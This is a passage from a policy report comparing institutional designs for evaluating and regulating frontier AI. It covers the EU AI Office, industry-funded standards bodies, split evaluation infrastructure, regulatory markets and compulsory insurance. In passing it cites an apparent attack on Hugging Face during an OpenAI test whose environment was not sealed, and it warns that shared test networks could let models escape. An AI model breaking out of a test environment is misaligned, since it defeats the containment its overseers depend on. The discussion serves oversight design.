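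Moving either body somewhere more neutral would have drawbacks. An institute in a technology department can recruit engineers and talk to companies that might avoid a police-like agency, and developers can stop cooperating with an evaluator that has no legal right of access. A statute that gave each evaluator a guaranteed budget, a fixed-term head and a right to publish would protect them without moving them. If Congress instead gave the Commerce Department power over licences and left CAISI's present instructions unchanged, the United States would come much closer to the arrangement it abandoned in nuclear power in 1975.

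The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The Office can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of outside scientists can also alert it to a danger. The Commission can then order a developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need permission to release a model, so the Commission would usually act after the release.

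The AI Office comes closer to having a dual mandate than either institute does. Besides enforcing the rules, it helps European companies develop and use AI, and the Act's statement of purpose mentions both protecting people and supporting innovation. Different units do the two jobs, a functional separation like the one inside the Atomic Energy Commission after 1961. An important difference is that the largest developers the Office supervises are mostly American, so the European Commission has less to lose when one of them does badly. This arrangement will be tested when a European developer is in trouble, or when the US government threatens to respond to a fine with tariffs.

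A clear benefit of having one Office both evaluate and enforce is that it can act on faults its staff find without having to persuade another body. The NTSB, by contrast, must persuade the FAA to act. The risk is that the Office's staff will defend an evaluation because the Office has already acted on it. Appointing outside experts in contested cases and publishing what they say would reduce that risk.

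| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who evaluates | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's two laws | State criteria for auditors, industry standards for audits | Registered auditors, including IVOs | The company, if it wants an audit | Nobody, under these laws |
| California's recommendations | The state | Licensed IVOs | Companies pay; the state might choose | State officials, subject to a court |
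| White House accord | The companies' promises | An external auditor | Presumably the company | Only the company |
| CAISI and the UK institute | No binding standard | The institute | Taxpayers pay; developers agree to access | Only the company |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The AI Act, with a voluntary code | The developer first; the AI Office can follow | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | The Commission, usually after release |

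### A standards body paid for by the industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Companies would pay for expertise that governments struggle to afford, and engineers could update a technical standard much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

American nuclear companies created something similar in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends experienced staff from one company to inspect another's plants. Its members pay for it because an accident at any plant could close all of them. Its reports are confidential, which helps people speak frankly, but private pressure from peers does not always work. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the NRC learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty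 and ordered the plant to shut down.

An AI body could easily adopt standards that its largest members already meet and newcomers cannot afford. It might also hesitate to fail the company that pays the biggest share of its budget. A compulsory levy would help, because a company could no longer threaten to stop paying. A board with a majority from outside the industry would also help, as would a regulator that has to approve the standards and can act when the body does not. With these changes the body would look much like the American audit board, which is funded by a levy and has still come under political pressure. Without a regulator behind it, an AI body would have no way to deal with a member that ignored its warnings, as the operator of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant did.

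### Separating specifications, infrastructure and evaluation

A proposal from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, would divide the evaluator's work among separate bodies. One would write the specifications, another would provide the testing infrastructure, and others would carry out the evaluations. In a test of a model's hacking ability, for example, the specification would define what counts as dangerous, the infrastructure would be the sealed network where the model runs, and the evaluators would run the test and interpret the results.

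The attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for treating infrastructure as a separate job. OpenAI designed the test, built the environment and ran the models, so nobody outside the company was responsible for checking whether the environment was sealed. A specialist operator could check this for every evaluator, and small evaluators would not need to build their own secure networks. Results would also be easier to compare if everyone used the same equipment.

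Dividing work among bodies can slow it down, as happened in Australian electricity regulation. AI tests go out of date in months, and an evaluator who spots a better way to provoke bad behaviour should not have to wait for a committee to revise the specification. The separation therefore works best for the minimum tests that every model has to pass, with evaluators free to run any others they think of. The operator would need an inspector too, because a security flaw in a shared network could let models from several companies escape.

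### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, propose a larger role for private bodies. The government would set the results it wants and leave the methods to competing private regulators.

1. The government decides what outcome it requires, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it.
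3. Every company covered by the law has to choose one of them, pay it and obey its rules.
4. The government checks the outcomes and withdraws the licence of a regulator that misses the target.

Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of keeping AI safe, and could pay enough to attract experts. Early versions of SB 813 adopted part of this idea by letting private bodies certify and decertify models, although no company had to use these bodies. The final law kept the private bodies but removed their power to certify models and the legal protection that a certificate would have given.

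Companies would choose and pay their own regulator, the arrangement that led credit rating agencies to overrate mortgage bonds. Hadfield and Clark's fourth step is meant to address this. A private regulator that lets its clients cause harm would lose its licence and all of its income, so leniency would be unprofitable.

That answer holds for harms that happen often enough to be counted. If chatbots give some customers wrong medical advice every week, the government can compare the private regulators within months. The answer fails for rare disasters. Suppose each client of a good regulator has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year, and each client of a lenient regulator has a 2 per cent chance. If each regulator has five clients, the lenient one has about a 36 per cent chance of a decade without a catastrophe (0.98⁵⁰), and the good one about 61 per cent. The government could therefore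 learn little from one clean decade about which regulator is better. For catastrophic risks it would have to inspect the private regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it was hoping to get from them.

### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, has proposed requiring AI developers to insure against the harm their models might do, much as drivers must. The insurer would need to know the risk to set a price, so it would have a reason to hire a strict evaluator, and it could refuse cover to a company that ignored the findings. If the law banned the release of uninsured models, that refusal would block the release. Joshua Ronen's plan for insuring company accounts relies on the same incentive to choose a strict evaluator.

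Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and nobody has such records for catastrophes caused by AI. The harm could also be larger than any insurer can pay. Supporters can point to nuclear power, which Congress made insurable in 1957 without any history of reactor accidents. American reactor owners now buy a first layer of cover from private insurers. After a serious accident, every owner would have to contribute to a second, much larger layer, so each has a financial interest in how carefully the others operate.

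A cap on cover considerably weakens an insurer's incentive to inspect. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, an expected harm of $50 million a year. If the insurer never has to pay more than $500 million, its expected loss is only $500,000 a year, so it will charge for 1 per cent of the expected harm and spend on inspection accordingly. A shared second layer like the nuclear one would raise that share, but AI has only a handful of large developers to contribute, whereas the United States has more than ninety reactors. Insurance therefore looks more promising for fraud, faulty advice and ordinary hacking, where insurers would soon have claims to learn from, than for the disasters that worry people most.
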